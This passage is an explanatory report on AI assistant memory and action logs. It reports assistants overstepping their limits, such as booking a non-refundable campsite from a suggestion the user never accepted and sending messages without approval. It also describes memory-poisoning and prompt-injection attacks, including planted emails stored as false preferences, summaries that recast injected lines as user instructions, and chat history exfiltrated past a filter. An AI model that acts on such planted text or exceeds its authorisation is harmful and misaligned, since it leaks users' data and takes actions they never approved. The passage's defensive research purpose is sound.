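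The danger can also last much longer than the visit. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when someone plants text that an assistant stores and acts on in a later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely says a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might leak all future invoices, long after the user has deleted the email.

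Summarising makes the record easier to falsify, because a summary often leaves out who said what. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that the instructions for writing such summaries typically don't tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared nine programming assistants that summarise long conversations. Five of them turned speakers' names into ordinary text before summarising, and 87% to 100% of planted lines ended up in their summaries as the user's own instructions. No planted lines did so in the four assistants that kept the speaker in a separate field.

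A stronger model wouldn't have fixed this, because the information about the speaker was lost before the model received the text. Tracing the text afterwards is also difficult. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in assistants, points out that planted content can still influence an assistant after the wording has changed, so a search for the original sentence may find nothing.

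### How often poisoned memories work

Reported attack success rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, and much of the variation comes from how an assistant stores and retrieves its memories. Dash and colleagues tested two assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model, so the difference between them should mostly reflect their designs. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted items and Hermes 67%. Stored items then influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. When the two stages are combined for each type of attack, about 5% of attempts worked from start to finish on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes.

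Hermes saves memories more readily than OpenClaw and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. These features help Hermes remember, but they also make it easier to poison. A complete action log would be even easier to poison because it saves everything.

How often a false preference gets stored also depends on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models from early 2026 by planting false preferences about users in documents. When the false preference concerned an action, such as where to upload files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 6.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 97%. But once given a relevant false preference, all six models, including Claude, acted on it in at least 60% of cases.

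Across the whole sequence from document to action, the attacks succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later task was related to the false preference, and in at most 5% when it wasn't. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant stored the false memory in 24 cases. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so 24 out of 25 isn't a general success rate, but the result shows that the problem exists in real products.

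*MemPoison* (2026) reports a narrower range, with poisoned memories changing the behaviour of ten assistants in 55% to 67% of cases. They did so more often when they came through a tool or another assistant than when they came from the user. Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable. Tailoring the planted text to a particular system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

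*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that one early study, which reported storing over 95% of its planted items, mostly used idealised conditions. Motwani's more recent results suggest that some newer models are much harder to fool. Claude Haiku 5.5 failed in only 2% of cases even without labels, but Llama failed in 93% in the same test, so the risk depends on which model a developer picks.

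Filters that look for suspicious text catch only some attacks. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of attacks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. That filter caught only 42.5% of attacks in which the planted text looked like an ordinary fact. The sentence "our bank details have changed" contains nothing suspicious, and honest suppliers write it too, so the only way to spot a fraudulent version is to check its source or phone the supplier.

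### When the assistant's actions look like the user's

A log that records the assistant's actions in the same form as the user's can increasingly reflect the assistant's habits, even without an attacker. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the loop that causes this, in which an assistant's decisions determine what it stores, and those records shape its later decisions.

Suppose a user has bought coffee ten times, choosing one brand six times and other brands four times. The assistant then takes over and always buys the most common brand. After 40 more purchases, that brand accounts for 46 of 50, or 92%. Judging by the log, the user now appears to have a strong preference, but they chose that brand only 60% of the time when buying for themselves. If the assistant later needs 90% confidence to buy without asking, its own purchases will have raised the figure above that threshold.

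An assistant's suggestion can be mistaken for a user's habit in the same way. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, an assistant offered to book campsites automatically whenever they became available, but the user never accepted. When a request later came up for a booking with a $95 non-refundable deposit, three assistants that had only this suggestion in memory all made the booking.

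Poisoned memories can also grow through this loop. Yang and colleagues followed planted text through later sessions and found that an assistant sometimes acted on it and then stored a record of what it had done. When that happens, deleting the original entry no longer removes the problem. Dash and colleagues describe a more serious version in assistants that write reusable procedures for themselves. These assistants treat each run without an error as evidence that the whole procedure works, including any step an attacker added.

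### Keeping the record honest

The simplest remedy is to keep the user's actions and the assistant's actions in separate records and to learn preferences only from the user's record. In the coffee example, the user's record would stay at six purchases out of ten. Investigating mistakes would still require the assistant's record. When the user corrects or approves something the assistant did, the correction or approval belongs in the user's record, along with what the assistant had proposed.

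Summaries should also record who said what. The four programs that resisted Dabirsiaghi's attack did so by storing the speaker's identity in a field that outside text can't alter. This works better than repairing a summary later, but a repair is still useful for programs that have already lost the information. Dabirsiaghi tested a check that compares each statement a summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

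Girrens and Wang preserve labels across sessions. In their example, an assistant reads an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model receives only a description of the stored invoice. The account number stays hidden until the payment step and still carries the label it received on Monday, so the system can refuse to use it. In a version of AgentDojo with tasks spread over several requests, this cut successful attacks to 0.2%, but completed tasks also fell from 62.5% to 35.3% because so many legitimate tasks depend on outside information.

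Another safeguard is never to let a memory authorise an action by itself, since even an accurate record of a habit isn't permission. For example, this month's payment would need a current request or a standing instruction that the system can trace to the user. Under this rule, a planted preference might still affect which invoice the assistant suggests paying, but it couldn't start a payment.

PACE applies this rule by taking authority only from the user's authenticated request. Across eight security benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14 others. It completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected assistant, a much smaller loss than with FIDES or SPA. However, Li and colleagues proved their security guarantees for a strict version of PACE and ran the experiments on a looser one, which can restore some actions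 after a block, so the full guarantees don't apply to the version they tested.

### Detecting changes with linked hashes

All of these safeguards fail if someone can rewrite the record. PACE uses an append-only log, meaning its software adds new entries and never edits old ones. A checker can then review a decision without rerunning the assistant. But an attacker who controls the computer may be able to edit the file directly.

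Linked hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its own content plus the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

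Here is the supplier example as a chain of three entries. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:02, email gives new account ending in 8820, unverified | None | a41f |
| 2 | 9:30, user asks to pay the usual supplier | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 9:31, assistant proposes paying 8820, system asks user | 7c09 | e2b6 |

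Suppose the money goes to a fraudster, and someone later edits entry 1 so that the user appears to have typed the new account number. The fingerprint of entry 1 changes, perhaps to 90d3, but entry 2 still contains the old one, a41f. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

A more careful forger who can rewrite the whole file would also recalculate entries 2 and 3. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in a different fingerprint from e2b6. This can be detected only if someone has kept a copy of e2b6 where the forger can't reach it, such as on another company's server. That copy would also expose a forger who deleted the last entry.

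A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the software wrongly records at 9:02 that the account number came from the user, the chain will still pass verification. It also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, for example because the user had paused the log. Finding those errors requires an independent record. In this case, the mail server's copy of the 9:02 email would show that the account number came from outside.

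## What a complete log reveals and who can misuse it

An action log can give away things that none of its entries states. Suppose one week of an office worker's log includes these four:

- Monday, 12:40: opened a document called "CV old"
- Monday, 12:55: read about a company in Leeds
- Tuesday, 18:10: bought a train ticket to Leeds for Thursday morning
- Wednesday, 9:05: wrote to a manager, "I'm at the dentist on Thursday morning"

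Anyone who reads all four entries will suspect that the worker lied about the dentist to go to a job interview. Without the log, the rail company has the ticket record and the employer has the message about the dentist. To combine them, someone would have to get data from both organisations and work out that it concerned the same person. An action log already has the entries in order under one name. The suspicion could still be wrong, since the worker may have a dentist in Leeds, but it would be hard to dispel.

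A user model makes the search even easier. If it contains the statement "User is looking for a new job", a snoop doesn't need to infer this from the log entries.

These products are also meant to combine everything. The newsletter Tech Brew reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked about a successor to ChatGPT that might, within six months, watch a person's computer all the time and have "perfect context of your whole life".

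### What ChatGPT remembered about 65 people

ChatGPT's memory covers much less than an action log, but researchers have examined real examples of it. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. The participants obtained copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, and donated them. The donated data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 participants.

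Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these memories, or 4%, and ChatGPT had saved the rest on its own. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", which would miss requests phrased differently and perhaps those in other languages. The share of unrequested memories may therefore be somewhat lower than 96%, but the search would have to have missed hundreds of requests to change the overall finding.

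GPT-4o then labelled what the memories contained:

| Content | Share of memories | Share of the 65 people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health, sexual orientation or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information, such as wishes, emotions or beliefs | 52% | 97% |

Health was the most common kind of specially protected data, and 35% of the people had some in their ChatGPT memories. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. But GPT-4o labelled 151 memories as specially protected, and users had asked for only 84 memories of any kind, so ChatGPT saved at least 67 of the 151 without being asked.

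These counts are rough. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 memories by hand, their labels for the two legal categories matched each other 88% of the time, but matched GPT-4o's only about 73% of the time. The 28% also looks low under the GDPR, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. That arguably includes nearly everything stored under someone's account, so GPT-4o seems to have applied a narrower test. The psychological labels were more reliable, but that category is broad. Nearly three-quarters of the memories in it recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference.

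Other entries were much more intimate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* quotes memories recording that one user was sometimes lonely despite having friends and family, another found marijuana helped them slow down, and a third relied on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors.

Most of the memories were accurate. GPT-4o rated 77% as something the user had said, directly or in other words, and 14% as logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The paper's headline accuracy figure, 84%, is instead the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories. The figure is 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that triggered it.

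The researchers also had freely available models write memories from the same chats, and these scored about 60% for similarity to ChatGPT's own. They concluded that saving a memory from every message would reveal even more sensitive information. Deleting the statements inferred from an action log does little good if the raw entries remain, because anyone who obtains the entries can run a free model on them and make the inferences again.

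As a defence, the researchers suggest rewording messages before sending them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of their rewritten messages no longer tied sensitive information to the user. Rewording would help less against an action log, which might record the original sentence as the user typed it.

### What browser assistants sent, and to whom

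In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded what AI browser assistants sent out of a test computer. The assistants are Chrome extensions that answer questions about the page on the screen. The version presented at USENIX Security in August 2025 covers nine assistants, and an earlier draft includes a tenth, Wiseone.

The researchers passed the computer's internet traffic through a program that decrypted and saved it. They visited 20 websites, half of which, including a university health portal and an email account, required a login. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then answer a question about it.

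Several assistants sent the full contents of web pages, including medical records, students' grades and private messages, to their makers' servers. Merlin also sent what the user typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax refund page. Harpa collected health records and private messages although its Chrome extension store page said it didn't collect user data.

Some information also went to other companies. Merlin sent users' exact questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites. Harpa and MaxAI sent the address of the current page to Mixpanel, another analytics company. The researchers observed Mixpanel receiving page addresses and events such as "the user asked a question". Mixpanel also offers recordings of everything on the user's screen. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, UC Davis' account of the research, gives the impression that Mixpanel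 made such recordings, but the paper doesn't report this.

An assistant that runs on a company's server can't summarise a page without receiving it, so some of this collection is unavoidable. But the assistants didn't have to collect private pages so freely. Perplexity sent only the page's address to its server, which then fetched the page without the user's login and so never received the private version. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website.

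The assistants also recorded much less than an action log would. They collected page content when the user asked for help, though some also responded automatically to every web search. The researchers found no sign that they tracked ordinary clicks and scrolling, so someone who read a medical record without asking for help probably would not have shared it. A continuous log would capture that record unless the user had excluded the site.

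To test what the assistants inferred, the researchers posed as a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s or 1990s, who liked horses. They revealed these details in different ways and then asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?" After web searches revealed the details, four assistants answered correctly about all five: location, age, gender, wealth and interests. These four also used the details to suggest holiday activities in a new browser tab.

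Ordinary browsing revealed far less. After he visited ten relevant web pages, including pages about expensive vintage cars, none of the assistants identified the man's location, gender or wealth. Sider and Monica answered correctly about his age and interests, but gave the same answers in a control test with no details about him. The right answer was always "yes", so an assistant that tended to answer yes would seem more accurate than it was.

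The audit is therefore strong evidence of what these extensions collected in early 2025, but weak evidence that they built profiles from browsing. Shaikh and colleagues showed that a system designed to build a user model can infer much more from a screen.

### Who could misuse the record

Documented harm, a weakness that researchers have demonstrated and a merely plausible risk call for different levels of concern. The public evidence on Computer History still showed only a plausible risk when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added the feature to its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns*, classes the feature as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm. An AI system wrote the entry, so it isn't the result of an investigation.

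| Who | Access needed | Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | A malicious program on the user's computer | Fraud, blackmail | Demonstrated weakness |
| Outside attacker | Planted text that the assistant reads | Leaked chats and memories | Demonstrated weakness |
| Partner or relative | The unlocked computer or its password | Control, retaliation | Plausible risk |
| Employer | Control of the work computer | Discipline, discrimination | Plausible risk |
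| Provider | Data already on its servers | Unexpected readers, targeted advertising | Documented human review; targeting is plausible |

### Thieves and leaks

An infostealer is a malicious program that searches a computer for valuable data and sends it to a criminal. Kaspersky warns that infostealers for Macs have multiplied over the past two years and that their makers quickly update them to steal new kinds of file. Computer History's summaries contain no passwords or card numbers, according to Kaspersky, but would probably give a criminal enough information to fake a convincing urgent email from the user's boss.

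In the supplier example, the owner's summaries could help an assistant detect the fraud, but they could also help a thief prepare it. They might mention the supplier's name, the usual amount, the payment date and the person who sends the invoices. A thief could use this information to forge the email about new bank details and send it on the morning the invoice is due.

Malware that can read the summaries can often also steal saved passwords and active browser sessions, which are worth more to most thieves. The log makes the theft worse mainly by saving the thief work, since a model has already turned months of activity into readable notes.

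Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a Mac security group, demonstrated a related attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which malware already on the Mac could take over the app, read its chat logs and make it run commands. The attack took about a dozen lines of code, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026). Loupia adds in *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations* (2026) that the attack could reach the user's browser sessions, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 25 September.

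The same app kept chats unencrypted until 2024, when OpenAI updated it after the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed this out, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT macOS App Vulnerability Exposes User Conversations* (2024). Two years later, OpenAI released Computer History with unencrypted summaries. Encrypting them would stop simple theft of the files, but perhaps not an attack like Wardle's, which used the app that is allowed to read them.

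An outside attacker may be able to steal a user's history without running a program on the user's computer. In 2025 a security researcher planted instructions in a document and got ChatGPT to send the user's recent chat history to an outside server. The attack worked because ChatGPT had loaded that history into the conversation, so the planted instructions could direct the model to it. ChatGPT had a filter to limit which sites it could contact in such cases, but the researcher bypassed it. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that memories and other stored details could leak in the same way. The researcher had reported the bypass to OpenAI in October 2024 and had received no update on a fix by publication.

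In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported another such flaw, since patched, that got past restrictions meant to prevent leaks.

This kind of attack can take only what the assistant has loaded or can look up. An assistant that checked an action log before doing anything would load parts of it all day, often while reading emails and web pages from strangers. The secrecy labels described earlier could block many of these leaks.

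### Partners, relatives and employers

A controlling partner who knows the computer's password needs no technical skill to read the log. Kaspersky estimates that reading someone's Computer History would take about five minutes. The summaries might mention a visit to a lawyer's website, a message to a friend about moving out or a search for a flat.

Browser history can already reveal some of this, but many people know how to clear it, and clearing it wouldn't remove the separate summary on the Mac. The user could delete that too, or use a private browsing window, which Computer History doesn't record. But an afternoon missing from the record may make a suspicious partner ask questions. Even the list of exclusions could be revealing, because it names the apps and sites the user wants to keep out of the record.

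The security company Kaspersky advises people who live with an overly controlling relative to limit the feature or turn it off. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't describe an actual case. OpenAI also lets parents manage memory settings on a linked teenager's account, though changing a setting isn't the same as reading what the assistant has stored.

An employer can't turn on Computer History through administrator settings alone, because the employee must also opt in. But an employee may find it hard to refuse a tool that a manager recommends, and the summaries are stored on a computer that the company may own and manage remotely. OpenAI tells users of its Atlas browser that their employer or school might be able to see their activity.

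If the worker in the opening example used a work laptop, the employer might have access to all four entries. A manager could also use the summaries as a timesheet, since Computer History appears to produce a summary about every ten minutes. A gap could mean that the employee was idle, but also that they were reading on paper or had paused the recording during a call, as OpenAI asks users to do.

In Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, Ed Gaile of the software company Appfire compares Computer History to a coworker who sits next to you all day and writes down every click and keystroke, though a real coworker would forget most of it.

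### The company that provides the assistant

Many assistants already send data to their providers, so providers don't have to break in to get it. The best-documented case is human review. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT chats and rate the chatbot's replies. Some of the material was whole conversations, and some included sensitive personal details.

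The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations. It acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI also warns in its documentation for the filtering model that the model can miss unusual identifiers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

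Constantin also reports that the contractors can see a summary of the user's memories above the chat. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Hiding the name protects people less when such a summary comes with the chat, because a town, a job and an illness may be enough to identify someone.

Cox's report shows that contractors read people's chats, but not that they misused them. The contractors also had a reasonable purpose, which was to help make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with its users. Real conversations are probably a good place to find that fault. The stronger complaint is that users don't expect contractors to read their chats. Someone who works with the chats told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

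OpenAI didn't answer when Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked where it tells users about human review, but it pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Anthropic says it reviews chats only from users who turn on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. Constantin argues that hiding usernames isn't enough in the European Union, because the bloc's highest court ruled in 2025 that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them.

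The same review could expose parts of an action log. If a user's settings allow training, a contractor might see a Computer History summary that ChatGPT has used in a chat. Turning that setting off later might not prevent this, because the change applies to new chats and doesn't remove earlier ones that were already eligible, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026).

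The evidence on advertising is weaker. Yash Vekaria, who led the browser audit, told UC Davis that Merlin's transfers to Google Analytics could be used to target adverts at a user. The researchers observed the transfers but not any resulting adverts.

A log or user model would be valuable to an advertiser. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* points out that advertising platforms usually infer people's interests from their behaviour, whereas ChatGPT's memory contains goals and beliefs that people have described themselves. One memory in the study recorded a fear of failure, especially over big career decisions. A company selling career courses could tailor its message to exploit that fear, and the assistant could deliver it during a conversation about changing jobs. This is plausible, but neither the memory study nor the browser audit tested whether such messages would change what people buy or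 believe.

### People who never agreed

A user can decide to accept these risks, but a log also records what other people write to that user. In the browser audit, Vekaria and colleagues found that assistants collected email addresses, entire email threads, and messages on workplace and social networks. The assistants may therefore have sent their makers messages written by people who had not installed them.

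People who write to the user usually don't know the log exists, and they can't pause it, check what it contains about them or delete it. Kaspersky gives the example of a message that is set to disappear. If the recipient's log has captured the text, a copy or summary may remain after the message has gone.

The chance of this happening grows with the number of people someone writes to. If a share *p* of people keep such a log, and someone has *n* contacts, the chance that at least one of those contacts keeps one is:

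1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If only one person in 100 kept a log, someone who wrote to 30 contacts would have a 26% chance of writing to at least one person who keeps one, and someone who wrote to 100 contacts would have a 63% chance. These figures are based on the assumption that each contact is equally likely to keep a log, regardless of who else does. But people who work in technology probably know many others who use such tools, so the risk is unevenly spread.

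By default, a log records what other people send the user in every included app and sends it to a company every ten minutes. Anyone who sends a letter or an email accepts that the recipient may keep it, show it to others or copy it into a diary, which can be just as indiscreet as a log. But diarists choose what to write down, and few send their diaries to a company. A log can also combine a friend's remarks from several months into a description of the friend's health or marriage that the friend never gave the user.

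The problem is worst for people whose work depends on confidentiality. A therapist who let the log include messages with 40 clients would expose all 40. Kaspersky recommends that doctors, lawyers and others with a professional duty of secrecy limit Computer History or turn it off.

If an assistant can also send messages, recipients may not know whether they are reading the user's words. The OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026) describes a flaw that let ChatGPT send messages without approval, though this entry is also AI-generated. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks before sending by default, but a recipient can't check either claim from the message alone.

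### How providers and supporters answer

OpenAI's main reply is that users are in control. Computer History and Atlas's memory of what someone browses are both optional. OpenAI adds that users can delete saved memories and conversations and decide whether the company trains on their data, and that it doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

Asking users to opt in works well for adults who understand the feature and can freely refuse it. It works poorly for employees under pressure to accept, and it doesn't protect people who write to the user, because they never opted in. A single opt-in also covers many later decisions about what to save. Participants in the memory study could turn memory off, but ChatGPT saved 96% of their memories without a specific request from them.

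Exclusions give the user finer control but take some effort. Kaspersky recommends excluding private messaging apps, financial apps and anything else sensitive, and checking at least twice a week for sources the user forgot. Following this advice removes much of the danger, but it also removes the records most relevant to making a payment or sending a private message, actions for which an assistant most needs to know what the user wants.

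Supporters of local storage argue that a log is safer if it never leaves the user's computer. If the model also ran locally, the provider's contractors couldn't read the log and it would stay out of the provider's training data. Local storage wouldn't keep the log from an infostealer, a partner with the password or an employer who manages the computer. OpenAI encrypts customers' content in transit and on its servers, but that doesn't stop a thief from copying Computer History's unencrypted files.

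Much of the data in an action log already exists elsewhere. Browsers keep a history of visited pages, mail services store years of messages, and banks record every payment. Someone who gets into a person's main email account can often learn about that person's health, travel and finances without any action log. For a user who already keeps all of this with one large company, a log may add fairly little exposure.

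The argument is weaker for details that no other service keeps. Depending on its design, an action log may contain a sentence the user typed and deleted, how long they looked at a page, or the order in which they moved between a bank's website and a divorce lawyer's. The theft of a log is also harder to contain than a break-in to an email account, because changing the password can shut the thief out of the mailbox but can't recover a copied log.

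## How long logs last and who can demand them

Deleting an entry from a log often leaves the same information somewhere else. The office worker in the earlier example read a page about a company in Leeds at 12:55 on a Monday. If the worker had Computer History turned on and asked ChatGPT on Wednesday to summarise the week so far, the information could have reached six places by Friday, when the worker wanted every trace of that page gone.

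### Following one event through its copies

| Copy | What it might contain | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw file on the Mac | The page's title and the time | Up to 48 hours | The app deletes it automatically |
| Summary on the Mac | "Researched a company in Leeds" | Until the user deletes it | Deleting the entry in the timeline |
| User model | "User may be looking for a new job" | Until someone deletes or revises it | Deleting the statement itself |
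| Wednesday's chat | The summary and ChatGPT's answer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Deleting the chat |
| Backup of the Mac | An old copy of the summary | Possibly years | Deleting it from the backup disk |
| Trained model | A slight influence on the model's numbers | As long as the model is in use | Retraining without the chat |

The worker can delete the summary with one click, and most people would probably stop there. But deleting an entry doesn't delete the statements based on it in the user model, unless the software recorded which entries each statement came from. Even then, the software may have to recalculate whether a statement still holds. If "User may be looking for a new job" rests on five entries and the worker deletes one, the other four may still support it.

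According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), a deleted chat leaves the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless the company has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, keeps weekly copies until the backup disk is full, so a copy of an old summary could outlast both the original and the chat.

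The last copy exists only if the worker's settings allowed training and OpenAI used that chat. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and each example changes many of them slightly, so a model contains no entry that someone could find and delete. The only sure way to remove an example is to retrain the model without it. "Unlearning" methods need less computation and are meant to suppress what a model learned, but it is hard to prove that they have removed it. The practical risk from a single web page visit is small, because models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. Still, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that nobody should assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

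### The order to keep deleted chats

The legal exception in OpenAI's deletion policy became important in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of this evidence.

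Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. Nearly four months later, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it had done this or would do it without an order. *Order* (Wang, 2025) therefore directed OpenAI on 13 May to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws required it.

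The order applied to ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans, and to most businesses that built their own programs on OpenAI's models. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. The two sides then reached an agreement, approved by the court on 9 October 2025, that ended the duty to keep new data as of 26 September. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of certain accounts listed in an appendix.

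If one person in Chicago and another in Paris had each deleted a chat in June 2025, both could have expected it to be gone by the end of July. In October, OpenAI would have been free to delete the Paris chat but still required to keep the Chicago one. OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The data probably goes back to April because chats deleted up to 30 days before the order were still awaiting permanent deletion.

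OpenAI also said that it wouldn't hand this data over to the Times or the court "at this time". An order to keep records doesn't by itself let the other side read them, but this order removed the main protection users get from deletion, which is that nobody can demand a file that no longer exists.

### The demand for 20 million chats

The news organisations' request to read chats was a separate dispute and covered different dates. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, the news organisations asked the court for 120 million, and the two sides agreed on 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as a random selection of consumer chats from between December 2022 and November 2024.

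The sides then disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it should do the search itself and hand over only the relevant chats. The news organisations had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to match their request, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest might include letters to partners, questions about immigration status and details of people's finances.

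Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026), Stein found that chats that didn't reproduce articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. If OpenAI argued that copying articles was rare, for example, the news organisations would need the ordinary chats to check. Stein also found that Wang had considered privacy, because the court had reduced tens of billions of logs to 20 million and OpenAI had removed identifying information.

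OpenAI complied. It says it runs a process "intended to remove or mask" personal information, and that the news organisations' lawyers and consultants can't copy or print material unrelated to the case. Letting them read chats under court supervision is very different from publishing the chats. But the remaining details can still identify someone, as with the chats that OpenAI's contractors read. The same process would work less well on an action log, where even the order of a person's activities can identify them.

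In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, generated before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". The case was then more than two years old, and if it took that long to discover 88 million conversations, an ordinary user has little chance of knowing how many copies of a chat exist.

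In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and had continued deleting them after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the judge to tell the jury about the deletions and to treat the missing logs as evidence against OpenAI. They had earlier accused the company of destroying about a third of all conversation data in the month after the Times sued. OpenAI attributed two other spikes in deletion to technical problems. In August it told the court that the motion mischaracterised events and rested on routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

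These are still one side's allegations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists court events up to October 2026 and includes no ruling on the motion, though the company chose which events to list. At the start of November, the judge had not yet decided the main question of whether OpenAI's copying was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

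The sanctions motion gives any company that keeps logs a reason to collect less before a lawsuit begins. That is the safest policy because users and privacy regulators may object if the company keeps too much, but once someone sues, it can face penalties for deleting data on its usual schedule. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, goes further in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't have collected all this data. That is too simple, because ChatGPT has to store the chats users want to return to, though it doesn't have to store every chat for years.

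### When the company holding the records is sold

Character.AI let people hold long conversations with invented characters, often over weeks or months, and stored every exchange on its servers. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under US law, Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets, which in this case included the stored conversations.

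Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this first filing only reserved their right to object. In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, asking the court to reject the planned auction.

The planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), summarising the California attorney general's description of the data, reports that each chat was linked to a user's profile. The files also included IP addresses, which can reveal a user's rough location, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some users, including minors, had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

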